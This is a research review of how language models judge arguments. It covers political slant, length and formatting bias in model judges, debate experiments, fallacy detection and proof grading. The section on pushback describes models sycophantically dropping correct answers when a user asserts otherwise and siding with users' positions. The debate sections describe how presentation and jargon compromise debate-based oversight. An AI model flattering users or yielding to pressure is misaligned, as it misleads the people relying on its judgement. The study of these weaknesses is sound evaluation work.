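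To test whether the slant was specifically political, Gubelmann and Karray repeated the experiment with chess and poker players. Without examples, the models favoured chess players by 7 points on average, about as much as they had favoured Democrats. With 32 examples the average fell to 1 point, and the researchers conclude that the political slant is more firmly rooted. But the average is small mostly because opposite slants cancel out. Llama 3 70B now favoured poker players by 9 or 10 points, while GPT-4o mini favoured chess players by 8. The political slant differs in that most models lean the same way.

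Some answers in the key are also debatable. For example, it labels this argument invalid: any Republican politician is comparable to any Democratic one, so Haley is not inferior to Harris. If "comparable" means "about equally good", the conclusion follows.

A political slant found with one kind of test may not appear in another. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) found that models agreed most with left-wing parties on a Swiss political questionnaire, but mostly sided with centrist parties when they voted on actual referendum proposals. Translating a question also changed some models' answers. Mistral's answers were consistent across languages 50% of the time, compared with 98% for the newer GPT-5.4.

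### When a changed verdict is legitimate

Swapping Republicans and Democrats in an argument should not change the verdict on whether its conclusion follows, but it may reasonably change the verdict on whether the argument is good, because a premise may be more acceptable about one party than about the other.

The same is true of sources. Suppose a resident argues that the town council should ban plastic bottles because they shed particles into drinking water, and adds that a university laboratory measured this. The source gives the council a reason to believe the premise, so it can make the argument more cogent, but it doesn't affect whether the premise, if true, establishes the conclusion.

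Tone can also be evidence, though usually weaker. People who know a subject often speak about it more confidently, so a listener who can't check a claim may reasonably give some weight to the speaker's confidence. This isn't reasonable when the speaker would sound equally sure whether the claim was true or false, as a model does when instructed to defend an assigned answer. Tone also doesn't help a listener who has all the premises and only needs to check the inference.

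A test of these effects therefore needs to separate "Does the conclusion follow?" from "Is this a good argument?" Gubelmann and Karray asked models whether deductive arguments were valid, and some of their prompts also told the model to ignore the content. They combined the results across wordings, so the effect of wording remains unknown. Ozeki and colleagues found that telling models to apply formal logic or everyday judgement changes their verdicts, but not always completely. Asking a model both questions about the same mirrored arguments could show whether a slant comes from judging the premises or from misjudging the inference.

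### Order, length and formatting

The order in which a judge reads two arguments doesn't affect which is better. The newest evidence on order comes mostly from judges of chatbot answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on pairs of answers that an unbiased judge should call a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which a model prefers one kind of answer minus the share in which it prefers the other.

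| Judge | Prefers longer answer | Prefers formatted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.10 |

The longer answers were padded to almost three times the original length. The formatted answers had the same content as the plain versions, with features such as headings and bullet points added. Two people who judged 30 of the formatting pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, whereas every model judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. Length did not completely mislead the models, since they preferred a complete answer to a cut-off one at least 88% of the time.

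Soumik found almost no effect of order (0.04 at most) and concludes that newer training has largely removed it. But this test used two identical answers, which a model can easily recognise as a tie. Order is more likely to matter when two different texts are close in quality, as with the research proposals that Baig and colleagues had models compare. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) also found order effects in models that judge answers about images. These effects differed greatly between models, and the models were even more sensitive to length.

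Judges can become more reliable if they consider each pair in both orders, follow a rubric, write out their reasoning and call a tie when the two verdicts conflict. This combination raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5. But judging in both orders doesn't remove a preference for length or formatting, because the longer or better formatted answer can win both times.

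### Pushback from users

Many models change their answers to agree with a user, a tendency called sycophancy. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested whether the same counterargument persuades a model more when it comes from a user. They had eight models answer multiple-choice questions and paired each answer with a conflicting one from another model. In one question, a person replies to an argument with "Yeah, right. Like that's ever going to happen", and the model must name the fallacy. Llama 4 Maverick wrongly called this an appeal to indignation. The other model correctly called it a "horse laugh", which means ridiculing an argument instead of answering it.

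The model either compared the two answers side by side or received the challenge as a user's reply. The table shows how often the models switched answers, averaged over all eight.

| How the other answer appeared | All answers | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, with reasoning | 43.6% | 31.1% | 55.7% |
| User's reply, with reasoning | 56.1% | 45.2% | 66.4% |
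| Formal request to assess the bare answer | 24.1% | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 53.8% | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| "The answer should be C." | 84.5% | 75.7% | 92.9% |

Models were persuaded by the same reasoning 12.5 percentage points more often when it was presented as a user's reply. The difference was about 10 points for GPT-4.1 and 30 for Llama 3.3 70B, but GPT-4o mini changed its answer less often when a user challenged it. A firm assertion without reasons persuaded models more often than a full argument did.

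Confidence may not be the only reason the assertion succeeded. The formal request told models to weigh the new answer against their earlier analysis, while "The answer should be C" did not and could be read as an instruction. The two casual replies are a better comparison. Neither gives a reason, and models switched 31 points more often for the firm one, though the tentative one also asks a question.

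Switching was often the right choice because about half of the original answers were wrong, and in those cases the challenger was always right. Accepting the firm assertion as often as these models did would raise accuracy from about 50% to 59%, compared with 62% for judging side by side. If fewer than about 45% of the challenged answers had been wrong, the firm assertion would have lowered accuracy. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when replies were too short for models to finish reasoning, giving up right answers and correcting wrong ones looked like one general tendency to change the answer. With enough space, correction became the larger effect.

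Newer models have not clearly become less sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model tested gave users more considerations for their position than against it, with no significant trend since 2024. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged people's actions and opinions first independently and then in a reply to the person. The replies moved towards agreeing or taking no position. A model may therefore judge an argument more kindly when a user asks "Is my argument good?" than when the user asks about a stranger's argument.

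### Questions without a consensus

Asking a model to judge instead of answer can also change which positions it takes. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected about 900 questions that people disagree about or that nobody knows the answer to. Examples include whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music and whether there are parallel universes. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, answered the questions directly and could say that both sides were defensible. The models also compared or scored short texts defending each side, and judged debates between copies of themselves.

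The models were most neutral when they answered directly. They took sides much more often when they compared two texts, even though they could declare a tie. Radharapu and colleagues suggest that the neutrality of ordinary chatbot answers may be a facade.

But a judge can be neutral about parallel universes and still think one of two texts makes a better case, so choosing a winner doesn't necessarily mean taking a stance on the question. The instructions were to compare qualities such as relevance, accuracy and depth, and the researchers noticed that models paid attention to reasoning and presentation.

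Radharapu and colleagues also argue that judges keep their initial stance whoever is debating, because each judge declared ties at about the same rate with different debaters. But a steady tie rate doesn't show that the same side kept winning. Mirrored arguments like Gubelmann and Karray's would be a better test, since better reasoning on one side could not explain a judge's preference.

### Debates with known answers

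In a debate over a question with a known answer, two models defend opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. This tests whether the argument that seems stronger usually supports the correct answer. The judge's accuracy is only an indirect measure of how well it assesses arguments, because the wrong answer can have the better argument. If an innocent suspect had a motive and no alibi, a careful judge might reasonably choose the wrong answer.

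*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. The debaters could read the stories and quote passages, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. After a debate, model judges chose the correct answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. With a single adviser, who defended the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, model judges were correct 54% of the time and human judges 78%.

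Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was. Khan and colleagues take this as evidence that truth is easier to defend when someone can challenge falsehoods. The genuine quotations probably explain much of the success, since they gave judges facts they did not have, which is a legitimate reason to change a verdict.

Later studies gave neither side private evidence. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debates about Covid-19 raised people's accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, while a single adviser lowered it slightly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated unfamiliar topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The improvement was statistically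 significant, but the percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which is too small to show that 57.6% is better than guessing.

Model judges were much more accurate to begin with, and debate had mixed effects on them. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be due to chance. The small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also assigned a true or false belief to each of several copies of Claude Sonnet 4, then had them discuss the debates in groups of three. Copies in the minority gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. This could mean that the wrong side was more persuasive, or that the copies held more firmly to assigned false beliefs. The pattern reversed in groups of different models.

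Other studies distinguish persuasiveness from truth and quality. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models were most persuasive when they defended what they believed, but sometimes produced better arguments for the opposite side. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models were as good at persuading unsure people of false claims as of true ones. False claims were less persuasive to people already confident of the truth.

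Presentation affects human judges of debates too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) added features such as jargon, extra length or fallacies to one side of debates about detective stories, which shifted human verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average. They included only debates in which the change also swayed at least one model, so the average effect across all debates may be smaller.

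None of these experiments tests cited authority by adding an expert's name to an otherwise unchanged argument and measuring the effect on a model's verdict. The closest they come is testing jargon. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) examined the related problem of whether a judge checks a critic's claims or takes them on trust.

In one experiment, a stronger model solved a programming problem or visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the solution was correct. Hearing from the critic as well as the solver raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's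 objections. In the other pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself instead of checking it. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so one independent critique was nearly as useful as a full debate.

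## Finding fallacies and mistaken steps in texts and proofs

A model whose verdicts don't change with order or tone may still miss a real error. Researchers test for this by giving models arguments in which people have marked or planted a mistake, such as a fallacy in a news comment or a false step in a proof. A model can fail by accepting a flawed argument (a false acceptance) or by rejecting a good one (a false rejection). In mid-2026, the best models caught about three-quarters of the invalid proofs in one hard collection but correctly explained the error in little more than half.

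### Disagreement over fallacy labels

*Logical Fallacy Detection* (Jin et al., 2022) collects short examples of fallacies, mostly from teaching materials, and sorts them into 13 types. One type is ad hominem, attacking the speaker instead of the argument. Later collections use texts closer to ordinary debate, often with different lists of fallacies.

People who label fallacies in texts often disagree. *CoCoLoFa* (2024), a collection of news comments that crowd workers wrote with a language model's help, gives three reasons: datasets define the same fallacy differently, annotators apply the definitions differently, and readers don't always see what the writer intended. The workers were told to commit a particular fallacy, but annotators sometimes found another one.

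Annotators who discuss their labels can remove disagreements caused by carelessness. For *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (2025), two experts marked the exact words that expressed any of 20 fallacies, compared their answers after each round and corrected their slips. They kept the differences that came from two plausible readings of a text. Consensus was harder to reach after the first rounds, presumably because most of the remaining differences were of this kind.

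*ForEx* (2026) lets one statement carry several labels and measures disagreement between two annotators by Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the share of their combined labels that both chose. Suppose one annotator calls the argument about the unpopular mayor an ad hominem, and another calls it both an ad hominem and an appeal to popularity. They share one of the two labels, so the distance is 0.5.

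Even an undisputed label is not a verdict on validity, since an argument can be invalid without matching any name on the list.

Ajjour and colleagues' ArgBench measures reasoning about arguments by averaging scores on five tasks. Models must detect ad hominem attacks, choose among Jin's 13 labels, mark seven kinds of fallacy in a text, sort arguments into seven schemes, and pick out an unstated premise. GPT-4.1 got an F1 of 0.556 when it answered directly, while random guessing would get roughly 0.24 if all labels were equally common. GPT-4.1 scored 0.867 on ad hominem attacks, which implies an average of only about 0.48 on the other four tasks. The scoring is part of the difficulty because a model gets credit for marking a fallacy only if it marks exactly the same words as the annotators.

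Chain of thought lowered GPT-4.1's score to 0.465 and Llama-3.3-70b's from 0.524 to 0.396. Ajjour and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning suits these tasks poorly. But some models gave no answer. Qwen3-32b, for example, didn't finish its reasoning in 78% of cases. The researchers also found that models ignored the required format or had trouble with emotional language. The lower scores therefore don't establish that thinking about a fallacy makes it harder to spot.

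### How BERT chose premises without reading the argument

One of ArgBench's five reasoning tasks involves warrants, the unstated premises that connect reasons to claims. The task's history should make readers wary of high scores. Each item in a 2018 dataset by Habernal and colleagues has a claim, a reason and two possible warrants, only one of which makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

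Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found that BERT chose the right warrant 77% of the time in its best run, compared with about 80% for people without training. BERT still reached 71% when it was given only the two warrants, without the claim or the reason. Choosing the right warrant requires seeing the argument, so BERT must have been relying on the warrants' wording.

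The strongest single cue was the word "not". In 64% of the items, only one of the two warrants contained it, and that warrant was the right one 61% of the time. A model that chose the warrant with "not" in those items and guessed in the rest would be right about 57% of the time (0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5). BERT must have combined this cue with many others.

Niven and Kao removed the advantage by adding a mirrored copy of every item. The copy negates the claim but keeps the reason and both warrants, so the other warrant becomes the right answer. For example, when the negated claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the right warrant is that all other search engines redirect to it. Each warrant is now right once and wrong once, so no word in it predicts the answer. BERT's best score fell to 53% and its average to 50%, the same as guessing.

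BERT scored 77%, but this score did not measure the ability that the task was supposed to test. ArgBench takes its warrant task from the 2018 dataset, so the same cues may still help models, although a model that has not trained on the items has less opportunity to learn these cues.

### Missing pieces and lying witnesses

Two studies from 2025 test whether models can follow the structure of an argument. *Natural Language Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Gemechu, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Argument Reasoning Tasks (ART) dataset of 112,212 multiple-choice questions. The questions are built from essays, scientific papers, political debates and other texts in which annotators had already mapped which statements support which. Each question removes one or two statements from part of this map, and the model must choose what belongs there.

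The 16 tasks cover four argument structures. In a serial argument, one statement supports a second, which supports a third. For example, a speaker might say that a bottle cap choked a turtle, so plastic bottles harm wildlife, so the council should ban them. A question about this argument could remove the middle statement. In a linked argument, two premises support the conclusion only together, while in a convergent argument each supports it separately. In a divergent argument, one premise supports several conclusions.

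The wrong options come from the same text as the right one, so a model can't succeed just by choosing the statement on the right topic. Gemechu and colleagues tested four models and conclude that this kind of reasoning exposes the models' limitations. But the answer key records how annotators read the argument, and another statement from the same text might sometimes fit just as well. The tasks also don't test whether the support is any good, so a model could correctly restore a step that doesn't follow.

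Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025), in *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, used puzzles with a definite answer. The rule is to believe witnesses unless there is testimony that they are lying. One puzzle has four statements:

- Alice says that the train is late.
- Bob says that Alice is lying.
- Charlie says that Alice is lying.
- Dan says that Charlie is lying.

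The model must say whether to believe that the train is late. Nobody accuses Dan, so we believe him and dismiss Charlie's accusation, one of the two against Alice. Nobody accuses Bob either, so his accusation against Alice stands, and the answer is no. GPT-4o answered yes. It followed the chain from Alice through Charlie to Dan but left Bob out of its conclusion. When the researchers reversed the order of the statements, it answered correctly.

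In the simplest puzzles, each witness accuses the previous one, so the answer is yes when the number of witnesses is odd. With up to 25 witnesses, GPT-4o was right 72% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 77%. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview solved all 75 puzzles it received.

Accuracy can be misleading on puzzles with several chains. The right answer was yes in only about 9% of them, so always answering no would be right about 91% of the time. The error rates below are calculated from the published scores.

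| Model and order of statements | Accuracy | Believed Alice wrongly | Disbelieved Alice wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, original order | 52% | 52% | 5% |
| GPT-4o, shuffled | 75% | 25% | 24% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, original order | 87% | 12% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shuffled | 90% | 5% | 65% |

Shuffling does not change who accuses whom, but after it both models less often answered that "Alice", the first witness in each puzzle, should be believed. Steging and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o tends to treat the first statement in its input as true, which would explain its results. Both models' accuracy rose, but Claude became much worse at identifying the cases where Alice should be believed.

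The rule is slightly ambiguous. Taken literally, it means disbelieving anyone who is accused, even by a liar, but the intended answers ignore accusations from discredited witnesses. The ambiguity can't explain the models' most common mistake in the simple chains, which was to believe the first witness, because that is wrong under both readings.

### Noticing an error and naming it

A model may reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested separately whether models could recognize that a solution was flawed and whether they could identify the flaw. Their five datasets cover mathematics, science, medicine, law, programming and Lojban, an artificial language. Experts checked the solutions and described or located the errors. Some errors arose when a model answered a hard question, and others were made deliberately.

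On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but much worse at identifying the error. A single clinician also had difficulty identifying errors in solutions to medical questions that were chosen because GPT-4 had mostly failed them. The clinician judged 58% of the solutions correctly but named the reference error in only 34% of the flawed ones, and almost all the models did better.

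Errors are especially hard to find when the conclusion is right. In one test, experts judged explanations of why a computer program did or didn't work. They identified the error 60% of the time when the explanation reached the wrong verdict, but only 26% of the time when it reached the right verdict by faulty reasoning. The models also scored lower in the second case. This resembles the belief bias found with syllogisms, though the experts' low agreement suggests that the errors were also harder to define.

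Mathematics allows a more exact test because researchers can number the steps. *ProcessBench* (2024) requires a model to identify the first wrong step or state that there is none. It excludes later steps because they are hard to classify. For example, if a solution wrongly calculates that x = 2 and then doubles it to get 4, the doubling is valid but its result is wrong.

Identifying the faulty step doesn't prove that a model understands the error. In an example from *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a model correctly identified the faulty step in a problem about handshakes but then gave 22 as the corrected answer instead of 12. The researchers therefore also required a correction that led to a valid solution.

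*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a more difficult test. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 attempted recent competition problems, and mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They counted a step as wrong if it lacked sufficient support or rested on an earlier mistake, and 42% of the steps were wrong by this standard.

The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on wrong ones. A model that approves every step scores 50%. GPT-5 scored 86.5% and GPT-4.1 only 56.2%. Both accuracies can be calculated from balanced accuracy and their harmonic mean, which is also published. GPT-4.1 approved about 98% of the correct steps but caught only about 14% of the wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4 caught about 44%. GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, but its weakness is still striking because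 it was the best model on ArgBench.

GPT-5 was also worse at locating mistakes than at detecting them. Its balanced accuracy was 89.7% when judging whether a whole solution was correct and 70.6% when identifying the first wrong step.

### False acceptances and false rejections in proof grading

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed results for recent models. Experts judged 888 model-written proofs of university-level problems and distinguished fatal errors from slips that are easy to repair. Models then judged the same proofs. The table also shows how well each model wrote its own proofs.

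| Model | Score on its own proofs (undergraduate level) | Valid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 64.5 | 21% | 27% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 22% | 29% | 56% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.5 | 18% | 33% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.0 | 33% | 35% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.0 | 9% | 45% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5 | 6% | 51% | 39% |
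| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5 | 5% | 61% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 4% | 62% | 35% |

Most of these models were too lenient. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected hardly any valid proofs but accepted most of the invalid ones. The last column is stricter because another model compared each explanation with the experts' analysis. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but its explanation was inadequate in about a quarter of those cases.

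These rates would probably be lower on an ordinary mixture of proofs. Kong and colleagues had a smaller model judge each candidate proof several times and kept only those on which its verdicts varied, which removed obvious cases. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026), which used Olympiad-style proofs without this selection, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a balanced accuracy of up to 87.7%, compared with about 71.5% here. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) cites an earlier finding that leading models judge proofs well, but it found smaller models inaccurate or biased towards proofs by certain models.

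Naik and colleagues compared two leading models with four smaller ones. The smaller models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often, but the difference in rejecting valid proofs was only 1.1 points. Two kinds of false acceptance were common in all the models. In one, the model repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it. In the other, it identified a missing justification, supplied its own and passed the proof as if the writer had included it.

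The second habit is normal in everyday conversation, where listeners fill in unstated premises, but in a proof it hides the error. The researchers make use of the habit in one of their prompts, which has the model repair the proof and then reject the original if it needed substantial repairs.

A stricter prompt that demanded step-by-step checking nearly eliminated false acceptances for most models but made them reject many valid proofs. Naik and colleagues got better results by calling a model 12 times with varied prompts and accepting a proof if the model approved it at least eight times. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one dataset from 75.5% to 85.2%.

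Kong and colleagues' own checking system is stricter, accepting a proof only if eight separate checks all approve it. If each check independently missed half of all fatal errors, all eight would miss only one in 256. But if each independently rejected 5% of valid proofs, together they would reject 34% of them. Real checks make some of the same mistakes, so the system would catch fewer errors and reject fewer valid proofs than these figures suggest.

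### Partial credit and unstated conventions

Olympiad graders score each proof from 0 to 7, so they must judge how serious an error is. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which introduced Google's IMO-Bench, models assigned each proof one of four grades. The best model, o3, matched the experts' grade 54% of the time. A different grader, which had reference solutions and marking guidelines, scored the proofs of 14 models, and its average scores for them correlated with the experts' averages at 0.93 to 0.96. Averaging over 30 problems cancels many individual grading mistakes, so a grader can rank models well and still be unreliable on any one proof.

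In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to make 48 flawed ones. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and counts a two-point difference four times as heavily as a one-point difference. Two experts agreed at 0.76. Models stayed below 0.70 even with the reference solution and marking scheme, and reached at most 0.53 without them. Since the flawed solutions were edited versions of the reference solution, a model given the reference could have found some errors just by comparing the two texts.

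Ospanov and colleagues examined four models more closely. Three graded too high, by 1.4 to 2.2 points on average, with Kimi-K2.5 furthest off, and the fourth, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, graded 0.6 points too low. They then had each model argue for every possible grade and judge its own arguments. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement from 0.45 to 0.63 and reduced its overgrading from 1.4 points to 0.3.

Polished writing can also get a proof more credit than it deserves. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a grader whose scores were more than one point too high on 10.8% of solutions and more than one point too low on 12.2%. It tended to reward sophisticated terminology without checking that the method applied, and to treat a false central claim as merely a missing detail.

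Some false rejections are reasonable disagreements about what a proof may leave out. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a system that checks each step caught all 10 invalid proofs but approved only 8 of 11 valid ones. It rejected one of the valid proofs for dividing by matrix entries that the stated definition allowed to be zero. The human expert assumed these entries were positive, as they usually are in that field.

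Strong models can disagree with each other as well as with people. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), a GPT model and a Claude model audited the same 57 mathematical solutions. Both accepted 32 and both rejected 14, but they disagreed on the other 11, giving a kappa of 0.57.

### Whether good provers are good judges

Kong and colleagues' results only partly support the idea that a model that can prove a theorem can also recognise a bad proof of it. GPT-5.5 was the best prover and among the best judges, but Claude Opus 4.8 had the second-highest undergraduate proof score and accepted more invalid proofs than any other model in the table. GLM-5.2 wrote worse proofs than Claude but was a much better judge. An automatic checker scored the written proofs, so small differences between models mean little, but Claude's two results are too far apart for this to matter much.

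Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Judge?*, also distinguish producing an answer from judging one. They argue that debates between several models obscure this difference because they grow long and the models tend to settle on the majority's answer. Their method keeps only the best-supported explanation for each candidate answer and has the model choose among those explanations. Plausible misinformation often misled models on knowledge questions. On reasoning questions, models had some ability to tell good explanations from bad ones, but this ability was fragile under pressure.

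Models also sometimes fail to notice that a theorem they are asked to prove is false. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) cites BrokenMath, a 2025 benchmark of false theorems, on which the strongest model tested gave "proofs" about 29% of the time. A model that assumes the theorem it is given is true may make the same assumption when it grades someone else's proof.

### Proofs that a program can check

Proof assistants check proofs without relying on a model's judgement. In Lean, the best-known system, a person or model writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks every step against fixed rules and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. *Theorist Toolbox* describes this kind of check as one "the prover cannot satisfy by agreement".

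In 2026, AI models produced proofs of major mathematical results, and proof-checking programs accepted these proofs. Models can therefore construct long, original arguments that are valid in the strictest sense, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they only imitate the style of reasoning.

Writing proofs that a kernel accepts is weaker evidence that a model can judge arguments. The model can make many attempts and use the kernel's error messages to try again, while the kernel decides which attempts are valid. A model that recognised only one invalid proof in three could still succeed, as long as it eventually wrote a valid one. It does need some judgement to choose promising ideas, since blind guessing would never produce a major proof, but nobody can infer from the proofs that passed how often it would accept an invalid one.

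The kernel also can't check an informal proof until someone translates it. Naik and colleagues note that automatic translation still has trouble with the breadth and ambiguity of mathematicians' ordinary language. A translator may repair a gap without noticing, making the formal proof valid even though the original was not. The formal theorem may also differ from the one the writer meant.

Everyday arguments are even harder to translate because they leave so much unstated. A proof assistant would accept the argument about the turtle and the next town's bottle ban once someone added a suitable premise, but a person or a model would still have to decide whether the speaker meant that premise and whether anyone should believe it.

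## Training experiments on transfer to other reasoning

Training a language model on one argumentation task sometimes improves its performance on a closely related one, and training on formal logic has raised scores in mathematics and programming. Two training experiments that included IBM-30k tested their models only on other argumentation tasks, so they don't show whether learning to judge arguments improves other kinds of reasoning.

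### What would show transfer

To test whether learning to judge arguments improves other reasoning, a researcher could train one copy of a model on arguments and their ratings, and a second copy for equally long on other material, such as film reviews and their star ratings. Both copies would then take tests unrelated to rating arguments, for example in mathematics or planning. If the first copy did better, and did so again when the researcher repeated the training, it probably learned something general from the arguments.

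The second copy is needed because almost any extra training can change a test score, for instance by teaching a model to give its answers in the expected form. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four models to be cautious with their own money and computing resources, and three of the four then scored higher on average on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Learning caution was probably not the reason, because copies trained on other characters, including one who looks after a small town's mineral collection, scored in the same range.

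The tests also need to differ enough from the training data. A model trained to spot personal attacks in news comments that can then spot them in forum posts has learned something useful, but not a general skill. If its training also includes practice questions for the test, a better score is even harder to interpret.

Comparing existing models can't replace such an experiment. GPT-5 judged the critiques in Cooper and colleagues' dataset much better than GPT-3.5 did, and it is also much better at mathematics. But companies build each new model with more computing power and better training methods, which can raise every score. The two skills would improve together even if neither helped the other, or if learning mathematics helped with judging arguments but not the reverse.

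### From one set of ratings to another

Fromm, Berrendorf and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Argument Quality Estimation*, trained BERT on each of four collections of rated arguments and tested it on all four. Habernal and Gurevych's 1,052 arguments and SwanRank's 5,375 come from debate websites, and SwanRank's ratings measure how easily a reader can interpret each argument. The other two collections are IBM-30k and 5,300 of the arguments that Toledo and colleagues collected. The researchers split the collections by topic and kept arguments for and against a proposal in the same split, so no model was trained on one side of a debate and tested on the other. The table gives the Pearson correlation between predicted and human scores.

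| Trained on | Tested on Habernal and Gurevych | Tested on SwanRank | Tested on Toledo and colleagues | Tested on IBM-30k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habernal and Gurevych | 0.190 | 0.425 | 0.152 | 0.030 |
| SwanRank | 0.189 | 0.475 | 0.171 | 0.080 |
| Toledo and colleagues | 0.233 | 0.278 | 0.342 | 0.389 |
| IBM-30k | 0.262 | 0.370 | 0.383 | 0.481 |
| The three other collections | 0.233 | 0.491 | 0.384 | 0.465 |

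Training on IBM-30k gave better predictions on two of the other collections than training on those collections themselves, probably because IBM-30k is much larger. Size does not explain all the results, though. SwanRank and the collection from Toledo and colleagues contain about the same number of arguments, but a model trained on SwanRank reached only 0.08 when predicting IBM-30k's scores, compared with 0.39 for a model trained on the Toledo collection.

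Fromm and colleagues attribute such gaps to where the arguments come from, and conclude that different notions of quality don't conflict. But IBM's two collections share both a source and a rating question, so comparing them can't show whether the source or the notion of quality matters. Results on arguments from debate websites support the conclusion better, since a model trained on Habernal and Gurevych's convincingness scores predicted SwanRank's ratings at 0.43 even though the raters had answered a different question.

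That result is also odd because the same model reached only 0.19 on new topics from the collection it was trained on. Habernal and Gurevych's scores may be harder to predict. The model may also have learned something simple that works even better on SwanRank, such as a preference for longer texts. Checking how well length alone predicts SwanRank's ratings would help to decide between these explanations.

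Fromm and colleagues then tested whether training a model to rate argument quality helps it with other tasks involving arguments. They trained a larger version of BERT on IBM-30k and had it pick out the sentences in web documents that argued for or against something. Its macro F1 was 0.713, close to the 0.735 of a model trained for that task. Zelch and colleagues found that IBM's quality model gave medium scores to some sentences with hardly any argument in them. The two results may be compatible, because Fromm and colleagues picked the cut-off score that worked best on a sample of the new task, so a medium score could still count as "no argument".

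Transfer in the other direction was weaker. Models trained to recognise arguments or evidence ranked IBM-30k's arguments with Spearman correlations of 0.27 and 0.29, compared with 0.47 after training on IBM-30k itself. Training on both tasks together raised F1 for recognising arguments to 0.80 but left the quality correlation at 0.47. A comparison using a second task unrelated to arguments would help show whether the gain came from the quality ratings in particular.

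### From other argumentation tasks to a new one

The ArgBench study includes a broader test of this kind. Ajjour and colleagues trained eight open-weight models on all but one of its tasks and tested them on the one left out. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models on the left-out task. The table shows macro F1 for two of the five tasks they left out: rating arguments as low, medium or high in quality, and detecting ad hominem attacks.

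| Model | Rating: trained on this task | Rating: trained on the others | Ad hominem: trained on this task | Ad hominem: trained on the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7b | 0.512 | 0.519 | 0.844 | 0.819 |
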